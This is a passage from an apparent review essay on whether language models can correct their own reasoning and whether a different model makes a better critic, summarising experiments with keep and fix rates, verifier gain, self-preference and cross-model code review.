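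The evidence is limited. Yang and colleagues used eight models and eight datasets, but because of the cost they ran only some of the 64 combinations, mainly one model on all the datasets and all the models on BoolQ. They judged the fit by looking at the curves. The first round doesn't really test the fit, since the rates came from that round and the accounting for one round holds by definition. Their prompt also asked the question again without requesting a critique, so a loop with written feedback might behave differently.

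Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, applied the same model to reasoning models and measured how well it fit. For a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the predicted ceilings differed from the accuracy it settled at by an average of 2.88 points across five maths benchmarks. The error was at most 0.1 points on three of the five, so it must have averaged about seven points on the other two. They also used the ceiling to decide when to revise, doing so only if the starting accuracy was below a\*, which is equivalent to the break-even condition. They first tried to predict separate rates for every question, but those estimates were too unstable, so they used one pair of rates per dataset.

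### Rates that change between rounds

Yang and colleagues give a reason to expect constant rates across rounds. In their procedure, the prompt contains the question and the model's latest answer but none of the earlier ones, so for any one question, the third round is no different from the first. This argument doesn't apply to *Self-Refine*, whose prompt includes every earlier draft and critique.

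Even if the rates for each question are constant, the rates for a whole dataset can drift, because the easy errors get fixed first. Suppose a writer starts at 70% accuracy, the keep rate is 1, and half of the wrong answers have a 40% chance of repair in each round while the other half can never be repaired. The fix rate is 20% in the first round, 15% in the second and 11% in the third, and accuracy can never exceed 85%. With the first-round fix rate, the formula wrongly predicts that accuracy will eventually reach 100%. Yang and colleagues checked for drift in Llama3-8B and found both rates nearly constant for that model with the prompt they used.

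Rates can also depend on how an answer came to be right or wrong. Reitich chained two different steps. In the first, Mistral solved a problem and then solved it again after reading a worked solution from Llama 3.2. In the second, Qwen 2.5 checked the result and replaced any answer it judged wrong. Reitich multiplied the rates for the two steps to predict the final accuracy on new problems. With one set of rates for all problems, the prediction was off by 12 points on pairs of linear equations and by 11 on the most deeply nested arithmetic. Separate rates for each kind of problem cut these errors to 2 and 6 points, so most of the error came from using the same rates for different kinds of problems.

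### Questions of unequal difficulty

The formula for one round is exact for the questions used to measure the rates, but using those rates to predict accuracy on other questions is riskier. Reitich tested this with arithmetic problems at five levels of nesting. He used the first of his two steps, in which Mistral received a worked solution but no critique, though the same formula applies. When the new problems had the same mix of levels as the old ones, a single pair of rates predicted accuracy to within 0.8 points on average. When all the new problems came from one level, the average error was 7.1 points, or 3.8 with separate rates for each level.

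Unequal difficulty can also make a useless round look like successful critique. The model from the voting example is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% on the other half. If it throws away each draft and answers again from scratch, its keep rate will be 75% and its fix rate 37.5%, because most of its right drafts came from the easy half. Accuracy stays at 60%, which is also the ceiling that these two rates imply. A fix rate is therefore weak evidence about a critic until one knows how many errors a fresh attempt would have fixed.

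Verifiers have a similar problem when a system answers each question again until the verifier accepts. Suppose the 70% writer is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. Of the first answers that the verifier accepts, 87.5% are right, as before. Once every question has an accepted answer, only 84.7% of the accepted answers are right, because the verifier rejects more first answers to the hard questions, and retries then add those questions to the accepted set.

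### Errors that writer and critic share

The odds rule also assumes that, given whether an answer is right, the verifier's mistakes are independent of the writer's. In practice, the writer's errors must be no harder to catch than those used to measure the verifier. That is doubtful in self-critique, because whatever led the model to write a wrong answer may also lead it to accept that answer. In *Self-Refine*, ChatGPT approved at least three in four of its wrong maths answers. If the verifier in the example accepts 60% of the writer's wrong answers instead of 30%, accuracy among accepted answers falls from 87.5% to 78%.

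Extra verifiers help only if they bring new evidence. Two verifiers like the one in the example, with independent errors, would raise the 70% writer's accepted answers to 95% correct. If the second one always repeats the first one's verdict, the figure stays at 87.5%. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, derives what is left when critics share a blind spot. Let e be the writer's error rate, b the share of errors that no critic of this kind can see, s the chance that one critic catches any other error, and m the number of critics. If the writer repairs every error that a critic catches and spoils nothing, then

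remaining error rate = e × [b + (1 − b) × (1 − s)ᵐ].

For e = 30%, b = 1/3 and s = 1/2, one critic leaves 20% of the answers wrong, two leave 15% and three leave 12.5%. At least 10% stay wrong no matter how many critics of this kind the system adds.

### Revising only some answers

The break-even condition applies to any group of questions, so a system can revise one group and leave another alone. In one of Reitich's tests, Llama 3.2 received worked solutions from the weaker Mistral. The rates from earlier problems predicted a loss at every level of difficulty, and skipping revision kept accuracy at 84.9% instead of 64.9%. Real questions rarely come with a difficulty label. In a GSM8K experiment where one model chose between two answers from another, Reitich tested six features of the problem text, such as its length. The number of sentences best separated the gains from the losses, but he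 picked it after seeing the results for all six.

Zhang instead trained a gate, a classifier that uses the first answer and signals such as the model's confidence to decide whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model always revised and 86.0% with the gate. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the gate eliminated that entire gain. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that the gates were tuned without the test questions. Gating is also harder than spotting doubtful answers, because the gate has to predict whether revision will help, and a model that is unsure of its first answer may well get the second one wrong too.

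## Can a model correct its own reasoning?

A model can correct some of its own reasoning errors, but simply asking it to review its answer does not reliably work. When researchers tried this on the leading models of 2023, accuracy mostly fell. Later experiments have narrowed down the causes, and a few procedures raise accuracy, usually with much more computation.

### Review without an answer key

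Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-critique without outside feedback. They first prompted the model to answer a question, then prompted it to review its answer and find problems with it, and finally prompted it to answer the question again using the review. They allowed up to two rounds.

The tests were GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (five-option questions) and HotpotQA, whose questions the models had to answer from memory. GPT-3.5 answered more than 1,200 questions on each of the first two. The other models answered 200 per test, and the HotpotQA figures come from 100 questions. For the last column, a program compared each answer with the answer key and started another round only if the answer was wrong.

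| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
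| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Earlier papers had reported that self-correction raised accuracy by about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to the answer key, which was used to decide when to stop revising. A loop that stops at the right answer cannot lower accuracy, however poor the model's reviews are. On CommonSenseQA, random guessing among the untried options would fix half of the wrong answers within two rounds. Starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, it would reach 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached by self-correction. Starting from GPT-4's, it would reach 91.0%, more than five points above GPT-4's self-corrected score.

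Without the answer key, no model's accuracy improved on any test. Some losses were too small to mean much, such as GPT-4-Turbo's final loss of three questions on GSM8K, but others were large. GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on CommonSenseQA in one round, perhaps because the wrong options there tend to look relevant to the question. On GSM8K, it kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, but when it changed an answer, it replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than it fixed wrong ones.

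Asking a model to find problems in its answer implies that there are some, which could lead it to change a right answer. The team therefore tried three more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, including one that said the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". None raised accuracy on GSM8K or CommonSenseQA. For Llama-2, the prompt that lowered accuracy least on GSM8K, by 4 points in the first round, lowered it most on CommonSenseQA, by 40 points.

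Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was right. They also suggest that a good prompt already gets the best answer the model can give, so asking for a review pushes the model towards another answer without giving it new information. They tested models from 2023, which lacked the training that leads later reasoning models to check their work without being asked.

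### Weak first answers

Self-correction can also look better than it is if the first prompt leaves out a requirement. One of the tasks in *Self-Refine* was to write a text that uses 20 to 30 given words. According to Huang and colleagues, the requirement to include all of the words was clear only in the feedback, not in the first prompt. When they repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 with the original prompts, self-correction raised the share of words included from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement into the first prompt, the first drafts included 81.8% of the words, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

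In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed published experiments on self-correction, looking for flaws in their design. They call an experiment unrealistic if it relies on information a user would not have, such as the right answer. They call it unfair if the first answers are worse than they need to be, for example because the model gets the instructions only with the feedback. To show that a model can improve on its own work, an experiment has to start from the best first answers the model can produce.

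By this standard, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks through prompting alone. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to the method, such as those where the answer can be split into parts. A model that has listed ten names can check each one with a separate question. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training. They also point out that many papers never compared self-correction with other good methods, so even if it improved on the first answer, it might not have been worth the extra computation.

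### Planning and puzzles

GPT-4 had few errors left to fix on GSM8K, and on a multiple-choice test a model can reach the right answer by elimination. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, used harder problems with many possible answers, all of which a simple program can check:

- Game of 24. The task is to combine four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24.
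- Graph colouring. Each point in a network needs one of a few colours, and linked points must differ.
- Blocksworld. The answer is a sequence of moves that rearranges a set of blocks as required.
- Mystery Blocksworld. The problems are the same, but unrelated words replace the names of the actions and conditions.

GPT-4 wrote an answer, then judged it under a separate prompt. If it found a mistake, it tried again with all the earlier answers and critiques in view, until it approved an answer or reached 15 rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, out of 100 of each kind. For the last column, GPT-4 received the original prompt up to 15 times without any critique, and a program ended the attempts at the first correct answer.

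| Problem | One answer | Self-critique | Vote among 15 answers | Any of 15 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 14 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 42 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

In *Self-Refine*, ChatGPT approved most of its wrong maths answers. On two of these puzzles, GPT-4 did the opposite, rejecting 113 of 118 valid colourings and 100 of 103 valid plans in Mystery Blocksworld. The loop therefore usually discarded a right answer and went on to worse ones until it ran out of rounds. GPT-4's critiques of colourings often cited links that did not exist.

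On Game of 24, GPT-4 was a fairly good verifier, accepting 79% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. But only 5% of its first answers were right, so out of 1,000 drafts it would accept 40 right answers and 99 wrong ones. In Blocksworld, it accepted 85% of valid plans and 19% of invalid ones, and its first plan was valid 40% of the time. Self-critique gained 15 points there and beat the vote. So even in 2023, GPT-4 could improve its own answers when it was right fairly often and could usually tell a right answer from a wrong one.

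### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of problem, such as sorting words alphabetically and working out who ends up with which object after a series of swaps. For four of the five, people without special expertise marked the first wrong step in each chain. These annotators agreed almost perfectly, so the errors were not subtle.

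Five models then had to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 53% correct. Asking about one step at a time instead of the whole chain generally helped models locate errors. It also led to more false alarms on sound chains, since each extra judgement gave the model another chance to flag a correct step.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake, the team told it where the first wrong step was. PaLM 2 kept everything before that step, wrote a different version of the step and then finished the chain. Depending on the task, this fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, compared with between 5% and 22% when it restarted from a randomly chosen step. Knowing the location therefore helped considerably, beyond the benefit of trying again.

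Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding errors is the main bottleneck. But even when told where the error was, PaLM 2 left more than half of its wrong answers wrong on every task, so fixing errors was also hard. Giving the model the location also tells it that there is an error, which a self-critic has to work out first. The method can still hurt a model that is already accurate. On the object-swapping task, the team calculated that it would raise accuracy to 68.6% for a model that starts at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% for one that starts at 99%.

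A model that cannot solve a problem may not recognise a wrong solution, but lack of knowledge does not seem to fully explain why models miss errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the first error in a student's work even when given a correct solution.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may also be able to correct an error but fail to do so because the error is in its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error in two positions. In one example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the claim that the answer is 3 appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. The model corrected the user but ended its own reply without correcting the error.

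Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (share of errors corrected in its own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message).

A model that corrects 60% of errors in the user's message but 21% in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, on problems ranging from trivial questions to competition mathematics. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

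Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer in 57% of cases without the word and in 90% with it, about as often as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because most models learn from polished answers that rarely contain corrections. "Wait" would then prompt a correction that the model can make but seldom starts by itself.

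Tsui's test does not show that adding "Wait" to every answer would raise accuracy, because every reply in it contained an error. It measured how often models fixed wrong answers, but not how often they changed right answers to wrong ones. The models also hadn't made these errors themselves, and a model's own errors are harder for it to catch. When Tsui put errors that models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The position of the text explains at least that share of the failures. The models might miss the rest anywhere.

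### Reviewing in a fresh session

If a model overlooks errors because they are in its own text, it might do better reviewing the draft in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than those of 2023, on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. In the table, the F1 score is high only if the critic finds most of the planted errors and most of the errors it reports are planted ones.

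| What the critic saw | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| The whole session and an earlier review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| The original request and the text, in a new session | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Only the text, in a new session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

A review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the old one, but its lead over a single review in the old session was only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Song first reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, then withdrew most of that claim in a revised version. The broader advantage had come from the first of three runs. Song also excluded one run of ordinary self-review because its records could not be trusted.

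The comparison has other weaknesses. The critic wrote in Korean in the old session and in English in the fresh one, while the descriptions of the planted errors were in Korean, so the scoring may have favoured either side. Song also notes in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) that the fresh critic lacked the original request as well as the conversation. On this evidence, a second review is better done in a new session, but there is no good reason to expect a fresh session to do much better than a first review in the old one.

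### Preference for one's own answers

Song cites Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that models also tend to rate their own text above comparable text from other sources. Starting a fresh session will not remove this preference if the model recognises its own style or finds its own reasoning plausible.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had each of six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

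The models might have been lenient towards all answers, so the team also had each one judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than the other models' errors. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. A judge that accepts half of the other models' errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

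This may happen because the model makes the same mistake twice, rather than because of favouritism. When the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. A second look at the image therefore added little information. In a five-turn loop, where the verdict and its explanation guided the next attempt, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

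These figures probably overstate the problem for other material. The models had only about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and they accepted wrong answers to medical questions 22 to 34 percentage points more often than wrong answers about everyday images. Still, starting a fresh session without the conversation, or even the draft, does not stop a model from repeating the error.

### Procedures that raise accuracy

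Results since 2025 are less uniformly negative. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares self-correction methods on commonsense questions, mathematics and programming. The methods raised accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, and combining them raised it further but took longer. However, some of the methods used outside feedback or extra training, so the gains do not show what a model can do alone. Models that already reasoned well gained little, and plain chain-of-thought prompting was competitive and more efficient.

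Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, replaced the critique with a description of the problem. In their method, Self-Thought, the model reads the question and its first answer and writes a template that sets out the variables, the constraints and the type of problem. It then solves the problem again with the template and the first answer in view. These are the average scores over Game of 24, sorting words, finding a checkmate in one move, and two years of AIME:

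| Model | First answer | After Self-Refine | After Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 25 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 36 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 73 | 70 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 61 | 72 |

The last two are reasoning models, and ordinary critique still lowered their averages. Most of DeepSeek-R1's loss came from Game of 24, where Self-Refine corrected 5% of all answers but changed 38% from right to wrong. On the 30 questions of AIME 2025, it corrected six answers and made four wrong. A checklist-based method lowered o3-mini's score on Game of 24 from 87% to exactly 0%, which looks more like a failure to give answers in the required form than bad judgement.

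Self-Thought raised the average for all four models, but it also introduced errors. On Game of 24, it corrected 12% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and changed 11% from right to wrong. The gains are also open to the objection that Huang and colleagues raised against *Self-Refine*. A template might help just as much if the model wrote it before its first answer, in which case the method would be a better way to solve problems rather than a way to correct mistakes.

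Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, combined self-critique with voting. Four open models of up to 8 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each maths problem. Each solution then went through four rounds, in which the model continued or rewrote its reasoning, criticised it and corrected it. The final answer was the most common one among the eight revised solutions. On 500 competition problems, this method raised the accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 29.4% with an ordinary vote among eight solutions to 58.0%. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose only from 79.0% to 81.6%.

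Single corrections often turned right answers into wrong ones, as well as the reverse. The vote limited the damage, because one spoiled solution rarely changes the most common answer. But the method calls the model 104 times per problem, compared with eight for the ordinary vote, and Bilal and colleagues did not test ordinary voting with the same amount of computation. The critique also contributed little. When they left it out and asked only for rewriting and correction, the smallest model still scored 55.6%, so critique accounts for 2.4 of the 28.6 points that model gained.

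The best-known success is in mathematical proof. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang (2025) built a pipeline in which one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a proof, checked it for errors and gaps, and fixed the ones it found. The pipeline accepted only proofs that passed the check several times in a row. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A critic can check more in a proof than in a bare answer, because it can test whether each step follows from the earlier ones.

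All of these procedures rely on more than a single general verdict on the answer. Bilal and colleagues vote over many revisions, and the proof pipeline repeats its check. Self-Thought prompts the model for a specific piece of analysis. The tasks that Kamoi and colleagues considered suitable also involve specific analysis, and they considered them suitable because the model can check an answer part by part. The large gains came mostly where first answers were often wrong, as the break-even condition implies. All of the procedures use more computation than a single answer, so it is unclear how much of the gain voting alone could have achieved.

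Jin and colleagues tested whether asking a model a specific question helps it check its answers. When a model had accepted an answer but gave a different one on a second attempt, they had it turn the disagreement into a small question about the image. The model then answered that question without seeing either of its earlier answers, and a fixed rule used the result to keep or withdraw the acceptance. This withdrew 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones, so the specific question made the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But at those rates, the check withdraws more right answers than wrong ones when more than about two-thirds of the accepted answers are right.

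## Is a different model a better critic?

A different model usually finds more of the errors in an answer than the model that wrote it, especially if the two reason differently. Whether this makes answers more accurate depends on how capable each model is and which one writes the final answer. A strong critic that rewrites a weaker model's answers makes them more accurate, but it often does better by answering the question alone. When the critic is the weaker model, its rewrites lower accuracy more often than they raise it.

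### Verifier gain

To compare critics, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models accept or reject answers and measured how much this filtering helped:

verifier gain = accuracy among accepted answers − the writer's accuracy.

The verifier in the earlier example accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. With a writer at 70%, accuracy among accepted answers was 87.5%, so the gain was 17.5 points. In general, if the writer's accuracy is a and the verifier accepts right answers with probability u and wrong ones with probability v, Bayes' rule gives

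gain = a × (1 − a) × (u − v) / [a × u + (1 − a) × v].

The gain is zero when the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and it can never exceed the writer's error rate, 1 − a. With a writer that is 95% accurate, the same verifier gains only 3.3 points. The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of this gain. A verifier that accepts every answer from that writer gives the correct verdict 95% of the time but gains nothing.

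Verifier gain also predicts the improvement from having the writer keep answering until the verifier accepts. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 pairs of writer and verifier, allowing up to ten attempts per question and keeping the last answer if the verifier rejected them all. The predictions tracked the measured gains, more closely with ten attempts than with three. They can't match exactly because retries add harder questions to the accepted set.

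### Self, family and strangers

The study covered 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from seven families of related models, such as Llama3 and Qwen3. It counted models with only the first stage of training as separate families. The nine benchmarks included GSM8K, AIME, GPQA and general-knowledge exams. They also included three kinds of generated problem: Sudoku, matrix multiplication, and finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. In the main comparison, 21 fully trained models served as both writers and verifiers. Each verifier reasoned step by step before giving its verdict.

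Models gained least from verifying their own answers, slightly more from verifying those of other models in the same family, and most from verifying those of models in other families. Better problem-solvers gained no more from self-verification than weaker ones. Compared with weaker models, they tended to accept a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, also found that most critics, including some of the strongest, judged their own reasoning less accurately than that of other models.

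Lu and colleagues then measured how similar the models' solutions were by turning each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content, and comparing the embeddings for 132 pairs of models. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the writer's solutions were more similar to their own. Across families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose.

This is probably because a verifier that reasons much like the writer may make the same mistake and accept the wrong answer. Similarity therefore mainly raises v, which lowers the gain.

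Differences in ability may explain part of these results. A strong model verifying its own answers has few errors to remove, while writers from other families are mostly weaker and leave it more errors. Weak writers' errors may also be easier to spot. Similarity between models also partly reflects ability, since two strong models will often write similar solutions because both are right. The families also overlap, because the study's "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models retrained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The medical-image experiment also supports a bias towards familiar errors, since models favoured their own errors even after an adjustment for how convincing each writer's errors were.

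### Models that already check themselves

Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from self-verification. To find out why, Lu and colleagues searched the models' original solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". These phrases appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families, which did gain something from self-verification.

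An added self-check probably does little for such models because the remaining errors are ones an earlier check missed. The word search can't establish this, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything, and Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models also made fewer errors to begin with. But a comparison of Qwen models before and after reasoning training supports this explanation. After the training, they were better at solving problems and at verifying answers from other model families, but they gained less from self-verification.

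Gains were also larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic than on questions of fact. Checking a completed Sudoku takes far less work than solving it, but checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as recalling it. Matrix multiplication, though mathematical, isn't much easier to check than to do.

### Claude and GPT-5.5 review each other's code

In Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, the critic wrote the final answer, whereas Lu and colleagues' verifiers only accepted or rejected answers. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both set to high reasoning effort, each served as writer and critic, and the researchers tested all four pairings on 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench. The critic could not run code. It read the problem and the draft program, looked for bugs and inefficiencies, and returned a complete program, either revised or unchanged.

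Claude's drafts solved 106 of the 116 problems and GPT-5.5's solved 83. The fix and keep rates below follow from the counts.

| Writer | Critic | Solved before | Solved after | Failures fixed | Successes broken | Fix rate | Keep rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 30% | 97% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 30% | 88% |
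| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 64% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 79% | 94% |

At that keep rate, GPT-5.5 could not have broken even on Claude's drafts, because it broke 13 working programs and had only ten failures to fix. Both critics fixed most of the 33 failures in GPT-5.5's drafts. The loss on Claude's drafts and both gains on GPT-5.5's were statistically significant.

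A different critic was better for GPT-5.5's drafts but worse for Claude's. Claude was the better critic in both cases, and it was also the better programmer. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that, with only two models, they can't separate the effects of a critic's ability to solve the problems, its skill at reviewing, and how much its approach differs from that of the model that wrote the draft. The experiment also had no condition in which GPT-5.5 solved each problem again without its draft, so part of its gain from self-review may come from the second attempt.

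They suggest that GPT-5.5 gained from self-review because it checks less while writing. Its drafts took 39 seconds on average, compared with 86 for Claude's. The shorter time would fit Lu and colleagues' account of unprompted self-checks, but response time also depends on how fast each company's computers run the model.

#### Repairs and rewrites

Xiang and colleagues read some of the changed programs and found that helpful reviews tended to repair one flaw and keep the rest, while harmful ones tended to discard a working design. One of Claude's programs kept a sorted list to find the median of a moving window of numbers. GPT-5.5 replaced the list with heaps, another way of keeping numbers in order, and the new program failed. Small edits could also do damage, as when GPT-5.5 deleted a check that protected an edge case in one of its own programs.

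The researchers associate local repair with Claude and rewriting with GPT-5.5, but the evidence is weak. They did not count rewrites, and their table of examples lists the local repair they credit to Claude as one GPT-5.5 made to its own draft. One of GPT-5.5's few successful reviews of Claude's work was a complete rewrite. One of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had kept the test program from reading the solution.

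The prompt may have encouraged rewriting, since it asked for inefficiencies as well as bugs and always required a full program. Xiang and colleagues propose that the critic first decide whether to change anything, but they have not tested this.

#### Costs

A GPT-5.5 draft cost $0.19 on average. With self-review, it cost $0.31 and took 68 seconds, and with Claude's review, it cost $0.44 and took 112 seconds. Each additional problem solved cost about $0.95 with self-review and about $1.40 with Claude's review. But Claude's own drafts cost $0.23 and took 86 seconds, and no pairing solved more problems than Claude did alone, so someone who could use either model had no reason to add a critic.

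### The gap in ability

Zhang and Shrestha (2026, *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*) tested whether that last result holds more generally. They formed 48 pairs from 12 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and had each model in a pair review the other's answers. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge, programming and logical or scientific reasoning. As in the code experiment, the critic returned the final answer, but here both models also answered every question alone, so the researchers could compare the reviewed answer with the better model's own.

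This comparison changes how some large gains look. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's answers to maths problems, accuracy rose by 33.2 points. Yet Qwen3-8B was 6.4 points more accurate when it answered alone. Zhang and Shrestha call this capability transfer, because the critic mostly supplies answers that it could have given without seeing the draft. The averages over all pairs show the same pattern, and their breakdown of the outcomes also yields the keep and fix rates:

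| Critic | Keep rate | Fix rate | Change from the writer's accuracy | Difference from the stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the writer | 93% | 23% | +7.6 points | −3.1 points |
| Weaker than the writer | 93% | 7% | −1.6 points | −1.6 points |

Stronger and weaker critics kept about the same share of right answers, so they differed almost entirely in how many errors they fixed. Weaker critics also had a harder job, because strong writers leave fewer errors, and probably less obvious ones. The weaker critic significantly lowered accuracy in 22 of the 48 pairs and raised it in eight. When the models were at least 14 points apart, it lowered accuracy in 10 of 13 pairs.

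For each additional 10 points in the stronger critic's lead over the writer, the gain over the writer grew by 8.2 points, but the result fell a further 1.8 points below what the critic achieved alone.

#### Critics that follow the writer

In principle, two models together should be able to outperform the better one alone. In the average pair, the weaker model was right and the stronger model wrong on 7.5% of the questions, so a perfect choice between their answers would have added 7.5 points to the stronger model's accuracy. Reviews produced little of this gain because critics tended to follow the answer they had read.

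One problem was to count the natural numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B got 11 by itself. When it reviewed Llama's solution, it worked out the correct limit for the primes but copied the list that stopped at 29, and also answered 10.

When the critic had answered correctly on its own and the other model had not, the final answer was right 40% of the time with the stronger model as critic and 17% with the weaker one. The second pass itself did not cause these losses. In a smaller test, critics kept 99.8% of these right answers in maths and 91% on knowledge questions when they reviewed their own solutions, but only 65% and 44% after reading the other model's solution.

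Most of these runs had built-in reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, Llama's errors misled Qwen3-8B much less often, and it kept 93% of the maths answers that only it had got right, up from 77%. Its final accuracy was still 2.8 points lower than when it worked alone. That test used one critic on 500 problems, and some of the drop may be random variation between two samples from the same model.

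#### Choosing instead of rewriting

Reviews beat the stronger model alone in only nine of the 96 cases. In seven of those, the critic was slightly weaker than the writer, by at most seven points. When the models were this close, successful critics differed from the others mainly by leaving right answers alone. On questions that only the writer had got right, successful critics kept 92% of the answers, while critics that lowered accuracy kept 72%.

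The second model was more useful when it answered independently. Zhang and Shrestha trained a small classifier to choose between the two models' answers using signals such as answer length and token probabilities. Its choices were 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone, at 1.9 times the cost. Reviews cost 2.6 to 2.8 times as much and lowered accuracy. But the classifier needed training questions with known answers, and choosing the answer with the higher average token probability instead was 3.7 points less accurate than always using the stronger model.

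### Does the critic have to be stronger than the writer?

Early experiments suggested that using a different model as the critic helps. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, ran draft programs against tests, had a model explain each failure, and asked the model that wrote the program to repair it. Code Llama and GPT-3.5 solved more problems with a stronger model's explanations than with their own. With the stronger model's explanations, they also solved more than they would have by writing the same number of programs without feedback.

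People gave even better feedback. Sixteen participants explained the faults in 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong, and 52.6% of GPT-4's repairs passed the tests after their explanations, compared with 33.3% after its own. GPT-4's explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with only 7 for the participants' explanations.

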